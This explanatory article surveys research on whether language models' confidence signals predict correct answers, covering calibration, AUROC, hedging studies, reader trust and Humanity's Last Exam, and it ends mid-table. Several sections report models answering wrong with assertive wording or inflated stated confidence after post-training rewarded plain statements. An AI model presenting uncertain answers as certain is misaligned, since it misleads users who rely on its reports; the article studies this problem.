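# Does a language model's confidence show whether its answer is correct?

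## What it means for confidence to predict correctness

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them about law, medicine, programming and most other subjects. Some of the answers are wrong, and a wrong answer often reads just like a right one. Researchers have therefore looked for a quantity, in the model or its output, that tends to be higher when the answer is correct. They call almost any such quantity "confidence", and the word now covers at least five different things. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, object that studies often treat three of them as interchangeable: the confidence a model states when asked, the agreement among its repeated answers, and signals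 in its internal computations. "Predicting correctness" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the confidence numbers are accurate or only that they rank the answers in the right order.

### How a model produces an answer

Software splits the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through the model's layers in sequence. Each layer computes a new list for each token, called a hidden state, from the token's previous list and information from the other tokens. For example, "bank" gets different numbers near "river" than near "payments" (Türkoğlu, 2026, in *Large Language Models*). The model then uses the last layer's hidden state at the last token to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary (*Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, 2025).

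A formula known as the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. In the notation of Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, if L(y; x) is the score of token y after the text x, and V is the vocabulary, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(L(y; x))}{\sum_{z \in V} \exp(L(z; x))}$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. After an opening like "The capital of Germany is", the model should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a smaller one still (the three cities are from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, 2026). Even if nothing in the training text bears on the question, the probabilities still add up to 1 and some token still has the highest probability. The model admits ignorance only if "I don't know" is itself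 a likely continuation.

The program then picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. With random draws, the same question can get different answers on different runs. The program adds the token to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is finished.

The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, the model processes a huge collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine what each layer computes) to make the prediction fit the token that came next. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as comparing the true token with the predicted one, where "true" means only that the token came next in the document. The comparison doesn't check whether a sentence is factually correct, so a misconception that many people have written down also gets a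 high probability.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the main techniques: further training on chosen examples, rewards for outputs that people prefer, and rewards for outputs that a program can check, as in mathematics or code. Developers also train many models to write intermediate reasoning before the final answer. After post-training, a token's probability reflects both what a document would be likely to contain next and what earned reward, which can include guessing.

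### Five things that go by the name of confidence

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, and the model answers "Sydney". The table gives five ways to measure the model's confidence in that answer, with invented numbers.

| Signal | What it is | For the answer "Sydney" | Who can see it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confident wording | The assured tone of an answer: no hedges, precise detail, fluent explanation | "The capital is Sydney, the seat of the federal government since 1901." | Any reader |
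| Stated confidence | The number or label the model gives when someone asks how sure it is | "90%" | Any reader who asks |
| Token probability | The probability the model assigned to the tokens that make up its answer | 0.62 for "Sydney", against 0.35 for "Canberra" | A developer with access to the probabilities |
| Agreement among samples | How often the same answer returns when someone asks the same question repeatedly | 6 runs out of 10 | Anyone who repeats the question, but not the reader of a single answer |
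| Signal in hidden states | A pattern in the internal numbers that a probe, a small classifier trained on answers already marked right or wrong, turns into a score | A probe's score of 0.2 | Only someone holding the model's weights |

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) sorts the research methods into much the same five classes. Hedges and numerical confidence ratings belong in separate rows because a model can state an answer without hedging and then, when asked, give it 60% confidence. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) also separates them.

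The five need not agree. The model generates the stated "90%" token by token, just as it generated "Sydney", and no step in that process copies the 0.62 into the reply.

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole string, but the product shrinks with every added token, so long answers get low scores merely because they are long. Tao and colleagues therefore take the geometric mean, $P(y \mid x)^{1/n}$ for an answer of n tokens. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is about 0.71. Neither figure is the probability that the claim is true. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in two wordings. The model divides its probability between them, so a low probability can reflect doubt about the phrasing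 without any doubt about the fact.

Measuring agreement among samples avoids the phrasing problem if equivalent wordings count as the same answer. For a one-token answer drawn directly from the model's probabilities, agreement is a rough estimate of the token probability (6 in 10 for a true 0.62). The two measures diverge when the model reasons at length before answering, because each run can follow different reasoning. Tao and colleagues add that disagreement across runs is a property of the question more than of any particular answer. The ten runs in the example show that the model is uncertain about Australia's capital, whichever city it gave the user.

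The last column of the table matters as much as the definitions because people can use only the signals they can obtain. Companies serve many models only through an interface that returns text. Some interfaces also return token probabilities as logarithms ("logprobs"), but *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) notes that the number returned is often limited. Access can also differ between models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", while others did get probabilities from several GPT-5 models, at least with reasoning switched off. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a guide for developers who reach Claude through OpenAI's software, lists requests for logprobs as ignored. Outsiders cannot see hidden states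 unless the developer publishes the weights. A lawyer using a commercial chat window can read the answer's wording, ask the model to state its confidence as a number, and ask the question again.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between confidence and frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. In practice few answers share exactly the same confidence, so evaluators group them into bins, say 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins:

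$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N} \, \left| \text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b) \right|$$

Here N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, acc(b) is the fraction of those that are correct, and conf(b) is their average confidence. An ECE of 0 means that average confidence equals accuracy in every bin.

Discrimination is how well a signal ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, whatever scale it uses. The usual measure is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random, and bet that the correct one carries the higher confidence; the AUROC is how often you would win. With ties counted as half a win,

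$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{correct}} > c_{\text{incorrect}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(c_{\text{correct}} = c_{\text{incorrect}})$$

A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

Two imaginary models show how far apart these measures can come. Each answers 100 questions and gets 70 right.

Model A reports 70% confidence in each of its 100 answers, and 70 of them are correct. All the answers fall in one bin, where accuracy and average confidence are both 0.70, so its ECE is 0. There are 70 × 30 = 2,100 ways to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, and every pair is tied. AUROC counts each tie as half, so Model A's AUROC is 0.5.

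Model B gives 99% confidence to every correct answer and 95% to every wrong one. The correct answer has the higher confidence in all 2,100 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the model's AUROC is 1.0. But with ten equal-width bins, all its answers fall in the top bin, where average confidence is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.978 and accuracy is 0.70. Its ECE is therefore about 0.28.

Judged only by calibration, Model A looks perfect and Model B looks badly overconfident, but only Model B's confidence scores help identify which answers to check. *CALIBER* (2026) warns about models like Model A, which report their average accuracy as their confidence in every answer.

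Model B's fault is also easier to fix. Someone who has graded its 100 answers can remove the calibration error on them by relabelling 99% as 100% and 95% as 0%. Such relabelling doesn't change the AUROC as long as it keeps the answers in the same order (Grimbly, 2026, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*). Relabelling can't help Model A, because all 100 of its answers have the same confidence and would all get the same new number.

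Another weakness of the ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. With twenty bins instead of ten, Model B's 95% answers can fall into a separate bin, and its ECE becomes 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.292. The change is small here, but Lin and colleagues caution that the choice of bins can change which of two methods scores better. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), avoids bins but combines the two properties into one number. Lower scores are better, so Model A, at 0.21, beats Model B, at about 0.27, even though Model A cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. After the relabelling, Model B would score 0.

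### What a threshold needs

In most practical uses of confidence, a system accepts an answer if its confidence is above a cut-off, and otherwise abstains or passes the question to a person. A cut-off can only separate answers that differ in confidence. With Model B, a cut-off at 97% accepts 70 answers, all of them correct. Model A gives every answer 70% confidence, so any cut-off below 70% accepts them all, including the 30 errors, and any cut-off above 70% accepts none.

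Calibration helps with choosing the cut-off. Plaut and colleagues state that if confidence is calibrated, answering only when it exceeds 1 − ε keeps the chance of an incorrect answer to at most ε. Someone who will tolerate 10% errors can then set the cut-off at 90% without any test data. The rule fails on Model B's raw numbers, because all 100 answers pass the 90% cut-off and 30% of them are wrong. Model A stays within the error limit, but only because none of its answers pass, so it refuses every question. A signal that ranks answers well but is miscalibrated can still support a good cut-off, but someone must first check a sample of answers to find it.

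A high AUROC does not guarantee a safe cut-off either, because it averages over all pairs. A hypothetical Model C also gives 70 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. It ranks 27 of the wrong answers below every correct answer and the other 3 above every correct answer. Its AUROC is high, at 0.9, but its three most confident answers are all wrong, and any cut-off that admits a correct answer also admits those three. They are high-certainty errors, wrong answers on which the model's own measures show little uncertainty. These errors matter most to someone who acts only on the most confident answers.

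### Why a result may not carry over to other questions

Calibration and discrimination depend on both the confidence signal and the set of questions it is tested on. Guo and colleagues state that their methods for correcting confidence assume that the questions used for the correction and later questions come from the same distribution. If Model A gets 40 of 100 questions right on a harder set but still assigns 70% confidence to every answer, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.30.

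Discrimination can fail to carry over from one set of questions to another in a way that is harder to spot. For example, a model might answer 45 of 50 easy questions and 20 of 50 hard ones correctly, with 90% confidence in every easy answer and 40% in every hard one. Its calibration is perfect, and its AUROC is about 0.77 because a correct answer is more likely than a wrong one to come from the easy half. But within each half every answer has the same confidence, so the AUROC there is 0.5. The confidence separates easy questions from hard ones but doesn't help identify which of the hard answers are right. Someone whose questions all resemble the hard half might choose a cut-off based on the published 0.77, then find that it accepted all of the model's answers or rejected them all.

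## Confident wording, and how readers take it

Confident wording is the only one of the five signals that every reader sees without asking for it. It is also the least clearly defined, because different features can make a text sound confident. The text may lack hedges such as "I think" or "probably". It may use assertive phrasing, such as "I'm certain", or "the statute requires" where a more careful writer would put "the statute may require". Precise details, such as a date or an article number, give the impression that someone looked the matter up. A long, orderly explanation suggests that someone worked the problem through, and a professional register makes the text resemble what a lawyer or a doctor would write.

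Nearly all the research concerns hedges and assertive phrases, which linguists call epistemic markers, with some work on the length and form of explanations. None of the experiments below varied precise detail or professional language while keeping the rest of the answer the same. We can therefore only guess from related evidence how much an exact article number, for example, adds to a reader's trust.

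Stated confidence is a separate signal, so a model that would report doubt if asked can still answer in a flat sentence.

### Whether hedges go with wrong answers

By default, model answers rarely include words that express certainty or doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families 284 four-option questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of the answers contained any of these words, known as epistemic markers. The other 95% were plain statements, so checking them for hedges could not help rank them by how likely they were to be correct, just as Model A's constant 70% could not.

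The researchers then asked the models to express their certainty, using dozens of differently worded instructions, and about 65% of the answers included confidence markers. Answers with assertive phrases ("strengtheners") were correct 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The wording therefore carried a little information when the models were asked for it. Strengtheners appeared in 20% of answers and hedges in 14%, and together these figures imply an AUROC of roughly 0.60 among answers that had one or the other. Even that may overstate how informative the wording is, because it pools nine models. Two of the smaller ones, LLaMA-2 7B and Claude Instant, used hedges more often than strengtheners, so part of the gap may reflect differences between weak and strong models rather than between a single model's correct and incorrect answers.

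These models date from 2023. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested somewhat newer ones, including GPT-4o. They asked whether a model uses a phrase such as "fairly certain" consistently, even if it doesn't use it the way people do. For each combination of model, dataset and phrase, they computed what fraction of the answers containing the phrase were correct, then used that fraction as the phrase's confidence value on new questions. The calibration error averaged about 8% across seven models when the new questions came from the same dataset, and about 18% when they came from other datasets.

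The error grew because answers given with the same phrase were less accurate on harder questions. A reader who learned how often "fairly certain" answers were right on easy questions would therefore trust the phrase too much on hard ones. The ranking of phrases by accuracy also changed between datasets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21, where 1 would mean an identical order. These shifts were large because the seven datasets covered varied subjects, including mathematics, medicine, general knowledge and the holdings of legal cases (CaseHOLD).

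The 8% figure also looks better than it is. Within a dataset, answers given with different phrases were fairly similar in accuracy, so the scheme, like Model A, could be well calibrated and still do little to separate wrong answers from right ones.

### Whether hedges follow the model's own uncertainty

Perhaps hedges fail to track accuracy only because the model misjudges what it knows. In that case they might still be an honest report of its uncertainty. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned this possibility into a measurement. They define the decisiveness of an assertion as the probability that someone would give to its being true, judging from the wording of the response alone. They define the model's confidence as agreement among samples: the fraction of 20 repeated answers that do not contradict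 the assertion. For a response R with n assertions, the faithfulness score is

$$F(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \text{dec}(A_i) - \text{conf}(A_i) \right|$$

If six runs in ten give "Sydney" and the others give "Canberra", the confidence in "Sydney" is 0.6. A flat "It's Sydney" has a decisiveness of about 1 and scores 0.6 for faithfulness. A hedged version that readers would take as 60% likely scores a perfect 1, even though Sydney is the wrong answer, because the score compares the wording with the model's repeated answers and not with the truth.

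To compare models, Yona and colleagues averaged the score, weighting every level of confidence equally, so a model that always answers decisively gets 0.5. Five GPT and Gemini models, given ordinary questions, scored between 0.52 and 0.57, and none expressed any uncertainty. When prompted to hedge uncertain answers, the models scored at most 0.70, which Gemini Ultra reached on questions about obscure people and things.

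That 0.70 score is easy to overrate. A model that worded every answer so that readers took it as 50% likely to be correct would score about 0.75 on this measure, since 0.5 is on average 0.25 away from confidence levels spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its hedges would have no connection to its uncertainty. A score can therefore rise above 0.5 merely because the model hedges more. In the best-performing combinations of model and prompt, the researchers found a weak correlation between hedging and uncertainty.

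Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, repeated the exercise with 16 models and ten datasets. When the models were not told to hedge, their average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and their average decisiveness stayed near 1 even where they were very uncertain. Simple instructions to express uncertainty raised the average scores to between 0.50 and 0.62 when the researchers picked the best prompt for each dataset. Yet for 14 of the 16 models, the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence across datasets was below 0.25.

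*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) is the most recent test and covers 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. Like the 2025 study of phrase accuracy, it lets each model define its own vocabulary, but it assigns each phrase a value based on how often the model's repeated answers agree, not how often they are correct. If a model writes "perhaps" whenever its repeated answers agree 80% of the time, then "perhaps" counts as 80%. The study instructed the models to hedge when uncertain, so it tests how well they hedge on request.

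Newer models, and the larger models within each family, attached steadier levels of agreement to their phrases. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error was 0.08 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.12 on other datasets, though GPT-5's still rose from 0.11 to 0.26. But the larger models did not separate their phrases more clearly, which may partly explain the steadiness. The values of Gemini 3.1 Pro's phrases lay close together, leaving little room for error. Flagship models released later in 2026 might behave differently.

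Most of the information there was came from whether the model hedged at all. When Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as one of the phrases, most models kept a similar order of phrases across datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.88 for Qwen3-32B. When they removed it, the correlations fell to 0.39 and 0.27. A reader can take a hedge from such a model as some evidence of doubt, but has little reason to read "likely" as safer than "possibly".

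Models seem to hedge so little partly because of post-training. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT and LLaMA-2 models before and after training on human ratings. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" outnumbered strengtheners such as "I'm certain" before this training, but the reverse was true afterwards. They also examined a public reward model, a program trained on human preferences that scores answers during this training. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the human ratings used to train it, hedges were slightly more common in the rejected texts than in the chosen ones (5.02% against 4.47%). The raters disliked hedges and favored plain statements, but had no particular preference for strengtheners.

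### What readers do with it

Zhou and colleagues also tested how people respond, using a trivia game in which an AI agent called Marvin answered questions about obscure capital cities. Twenty-five people each saw the openings of 106 answers, such as "I think it's...", with the city itself cut off, and chose either to rely on Marvin or to look the answer up later. They chose to look up about 90% of the hedged answers. They relied on Marvin about 90% of the time both when the opening explicitly claimed certainty and when it was a plain statement, the style that models use by default, whatever their uncertainty.

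Three further groups of 25 players saw complete answers over 50 rounds and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong. Players gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. In one group, strengtheners always came with correct answers and hedges with wrong ones, and the players chose well 97% of the time. Another group saw five wrong answers with strengtheners during the first 20 rounds. These players chose well 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% afterwards, although the wording was reliable again. Players who saw five correct answers with hedges chose well only 66% of the time at first, but 98% afterwards. The groups were small, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude spammers, which probably raises all these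 figures. Even so, the confident errors reduced players' accuracy for longer than the needless hedges did.

Marvin's lines were scripted, whereas *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, preprint 2024, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) used explanations written by real models. In the part with unaltered explanations, 122 people each read 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they took from token probabilities. For the trivia questions, this was the probability of the token "true" when the model judged its own answer.

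The models' confidence ranked correct answers above incorrect ones with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78, and the readers scored 0.59 to 0.60. Readers who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject did not do reliably better.

The readers also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions, but this finding depends partly on the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions spread across all levels of model confidence, which included many more hard ones than usual. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a pool of 5,000 trivia questions right, but 63% of those selected for the experiment. Someone with a fair idea of a model's normal accuracy would therefore overestimate its accuracy on the selected questions. The readers' poor ranking of the answers is harder to explain this way, because the model's own confidence ranked the same answers far better.

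In a second part of the study, with 179 other people, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write each explanation at three levels of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") and three lengths. Readers trusted explanations more when the wording was more certain. They also trusted long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare nine-word statement. The extra text did not help them spot errors. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

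Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in *Quality Without Usefulness*. Written explanations of energy forecasts raised readers' confidence without improving their judgments, and the presence of text alone was enough to produce this effect. But the readers were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the result is weak evidence about people.

An explanation can contain useful information, though, and a May 2026 experiment suggests that this matters. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati showed high-school graduates hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The participants were split into five groups of 25, which differed in what they saw with each answer.

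| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| An argument that the answer is correct | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| A summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |

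Palod and colleagues' figures don't fully support their description of one-sided arguments and reasoning texts as "persuasive but not informative". Every kind of explanation widened the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, and the one-sided argument raised acceptance much more for right answers than for wrong ones. The increase for wrong answers was 3.8 points, or about four judgments out of a hundred, and the paper's main text includes no significance tests.

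The arguments for and against seem most useful to someone who mainly wants to avoid errors, since the readers who saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers. These readers had studied the subjects at school and may have been able to check some steps of a worked solution. Many people in the experiment on length knew little about the subjects they were judging, which might explain why extra text didn't help them.

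Palod and colleagues also summarise a 2025 experiment by Kim and others on general-knowledge questions. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on the incorrect ones. This fits the idea that readers gain most from material they can check against something else.

### A correct hedge beside a precise error

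Suppose someone asks two chat assistants how quickly a company must notify the regulator of a data breach under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). One replies, "I think it's 72 hours from when the company becomes aware of the breach, but I'm not certain, and there may be an exception for low-risk cases." The other replies, "Under Article 34(2) GDPR, the controller shall notify the supervisory authority within 48 hours of the breach." The hedged reply is correct. Article 33 sets the 72-hour limit and contains the exception, while Article 34 covers informing the people whose data leaked.

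If readers behaved as they did in the trivia game, about nine in ten would rely on the wrong reply, and about as many would look up the correct one. Preferring the more assertive answer is reasonable as a general habit. In the multiple-choice test, strengthened answers were right 53% of the time and hedged ones 32%. At those rates, if a strengthened answer and a hedged one are independent and exactly one is right, it is the strengthened one about 71% of the time. The hedged answer is still right in almost three cases out of ten, which is too many for someone who intends to act without checking.

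The comparison is even weaker when the answers come from different systems. One assistant may hedge because its developer instructed it to, while the other may answer every question without hedging. The difference in tone then reflects each system's usual style. To learn anything from a hedge, a reader needs to know how the same system words its answers to different kinds of questions.

A model can generate the article number "34(2)" without consulting the regulation, so the number may be very weak evidence that the 48-hour claim is true. It still helps the reader check the claim, because anyone who opens Article 34 will find no 48-hour deadline there. The hedged reply is honest, but it leaves the reader to find the provision alone. Lawyers have got into trouble by treating precise references as proof that somebody had already checked them.

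### Tying the wording to a measured signal

Wording can still be informative. The trivia players who chose well 97% of the time did so because someone had matched Marvin's hedges to his errors. Yona and colleagues cite a 2024 user study by Kim and others, which suggests that expressing uncertainty in natural language can reduce people's overreliance on a model. In practice, a developer would need a way to match hedges to errors without knowing the correct answers.

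Steyvers and colleagues tested a rule that chooses the certainty phrase based on the model's own confidence. For GPT-3.5, the rule assigned "I am not sure" to answers with a confidence up to 0.65, "I am somewhat sure" up to 0.75, and "I am sure" above that. To test it, they reused the ratings from the 179 people, who had seen the certainty phrases in a balanced mix, and kept only those where the phrase happened to match the confidence. In the table, the first number in each cell is the calibration error and the second is the AUROC.

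| Model | The model's own confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 / 0.75 | 0.26 / 0.59 | 0.15 / 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 / 0.75 | 0.29 / 0.60 | 0.23 / 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 / 0.78 | 0.17 / 0.59 | 0.11 / 0.69 |

The matched wording closed roughly a third to two-thirds of the gap in AUROC. These figures are somewhat optimistic, since the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same ratings. However, the readers' AUROC for GPT-3.5 was still 0.65 when averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, so the improvement does not depend entirely on that choice. On the multiple-choice questions, the participants' own final answers did not become more accurate, because they did not know enough to replace an answer they distrusted. Wording that signals doubt would be more useful to someone who can look up the answer.

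It takes less work to ask the model to do the matching itself. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues wrote system prompts instructing a model to reflect on its uncertainty before wording the answer. These prompts raised the faithfulness score by up to 61%, and people preferred the resulting answers in 83% of comparisons. This is the strongest evidence that prompting alone can help, but hedging more in every answer can also raise the score. When Liu and Cohan tried a prompt of this kind on four models, the levels of agreement behind the different phrases moved closer together, so the phrases became less useful for telling those levels apart. An external rule like the one above avoids this problem because it bases the phrase on a measured number.

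Even wording that perfectly matches a model's confidence will mislead readers when that confidence is misplaced. If a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the 48-hour deadline and the deadline is wrong, the rule for GPT-3.5 will still put "I am sure" in front of it. Readers would then see high-certainty errors in the system's most persuasive wording, and the trivia game suggests that a few such errors are enough to make readers worse at judging the answers that follow.

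## Confidence the model states when asked

Someone who distrusts the tone of the 48-hour answer can ask the model how sure it is, and the model might reply "95%". Users and automated systems often read this stated confidence as the chance that the answer is correct.

### Ways of asking

Researchers ask models for their confidence in several ways. The simplest prompt asks for an answer and a confidence estimate together. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) instead uses a separate follow-up prompt that repeats the question and the model's earlier answer. The model must reply with either a whole number from 0 to 100 or one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each label covers a tenth of the scale, so "Highly likely" means 80 to 90% and counts as 85%. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) uses a similar ten-step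 scale, but asks the model to reason about its confidence before choosing a step.

Ghosh and colleagues also offered the model a wager in which it could answer or pass. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and passing scored zero. If p is the chance of being right, answering gains points on average only when p − 2(1 − p) is above zero, which means p must be above two-thirds.

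A model's stated confidence is generated text, like its answer. Training can make "95" a likely continuation of "Confidence:" because people often write that number or because raters liked answers that came with it, even if the answer doesn't have a 95% chance of being correct. The model also has no record of how often its earlier answers with a stated confidence of 95% were correct.

A model's stated confidence is not necessarily arbitrary. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) describes an earlier study by Kumaran and others that traced stated confidence to hidden states close to the answer. The model computes a confidence value there while answering and retrieves it when asked. Its stated confidence can therefore carry information from the answering step, but that information may be about something other than correctness.

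### Errors on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in dozens of subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the company Scale AI built it with nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice. Models are prompted to give a confidence estimate with each answer, and the public leaderboard shows each model's calibration error next to its accuracy.

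This is a root-mean-square (RMS) error, which squares each gap before averaging:

$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N} \left( \text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b) \right)^2}$$

Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins.

When the test launched in early 2025, models typically got less than 10% of the questions right and had calibration errors above 80%, according to Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*. By August 2025, the top entry on an older copy of that page, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, had an accuracy of 25.3% and a calibration error of 50. The table shows the two most accurate entries in December 2026 and four others that can be matched to models in Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam*.

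| Entry, December 2026 | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest accuracy | 54.8 | 39 | 94 |
| Second-highest accuracy | 46.5 | 20 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 82 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 83 |

Part of the early overconfidence comes from how the organisers chose the questions. Contributors submitted more than 70,000, and a question went on to human review only if several leading models failed it (or, for multiple choice, did no better than chance). About 13,000 passed this filter. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 70% confidence to each of 100 answers, 30 will be wrong. On a test made up of only those 30 questions, the model would have 70% confidence and 0% accuracy. The filtering affects newer models less because they weren't used for it, though they may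 share some of the older models' mistakes.

Harder questions also raise the error more directly, because the model gets fewer right. A model that states 90% for every answer has an error of 85 if it gets 5% right and 35 if it gets 55% right. So the drop in error from above 80 to 39 for the most accurate entry may reflect little progress in stating confidence. At an accuracy of 54.8%, a model that stated 100% every time would have an error of only about 45.

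The last column of the table helps separate the two effects. The average gap between confidence and accuracy can't exceed the RMS error, so accuracy plus error is a rough ceiling on a model's average stated confidence. For the second entry, that ceiling is 67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had almost the same accuracy on the same test, but its error was 51, compared with 20 for the second entry. Question difficulty can't explain that difference, so the second entry must have stated lower confidence, or confidence that followed its accuracy more closely, or both.

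Even a very low calibration error would not show whether the stated confidence helps to find the wrong answers, as in the case of Model A. The leaderboard does not include AUROC, which would measure this.

The answer key also contains errors. In July 2025 the research company FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The benchmark's team partly replicated this, found an error rate of 18% in its own check, and later started HLE-Rolling, a version that it keeps correcting. When the key is wrong, a model can give the right answer with justified confidence and still look overconfident. If 18% of the whole key were wrong and a model answered all those questions correctly at 95% confidence, they would add about 17 points to the average gap. That could account for much of an error of 20 but only a small part of an error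 of 80, especially for models that answered few questions correctly.

### What the stated number predicts

Kumaran, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tested whether a model's stated confidence is an estimate of correctness. The design follows experiments in which a rodent smells a mixture of odours, chooses left or right, and then either waits for a delayed reward or gives up and starts a new trial. In Phase 1, the model answered a question and stated its confidence in a separate call. The prompts did not mention a later decision. In Phase 2, the model saw its answer again and chose either to commit, which would send the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain, which would send "I don't know" instead. Kumaran could then compare how well the Phase 1 confidence predicted whether the answer was correct with how well it predicted whether the model would commit to it.

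Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B took two multiple-choice tests, answering without reasoning first. The tests were a four-option version of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and a selection of science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, which has ten options. Accuracy ranged from 54 to 65% on SimpleQA and from 29 to 49% on MMLU-Pro. Every model abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones on both tests, but only by 3 to 22 percentage points.

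For comparison, Kumaran took the token probability of the chosen option and calibrated it on separate questions. The table gives the range across the eight combinations. The "decision–truth gap" is the AUROC for predicting the later decision minus the AUROC for predicting correctness:

$$\Delta_{DT} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Decision–truth gap | Median gap |
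| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence, ten labels | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Calibrated token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

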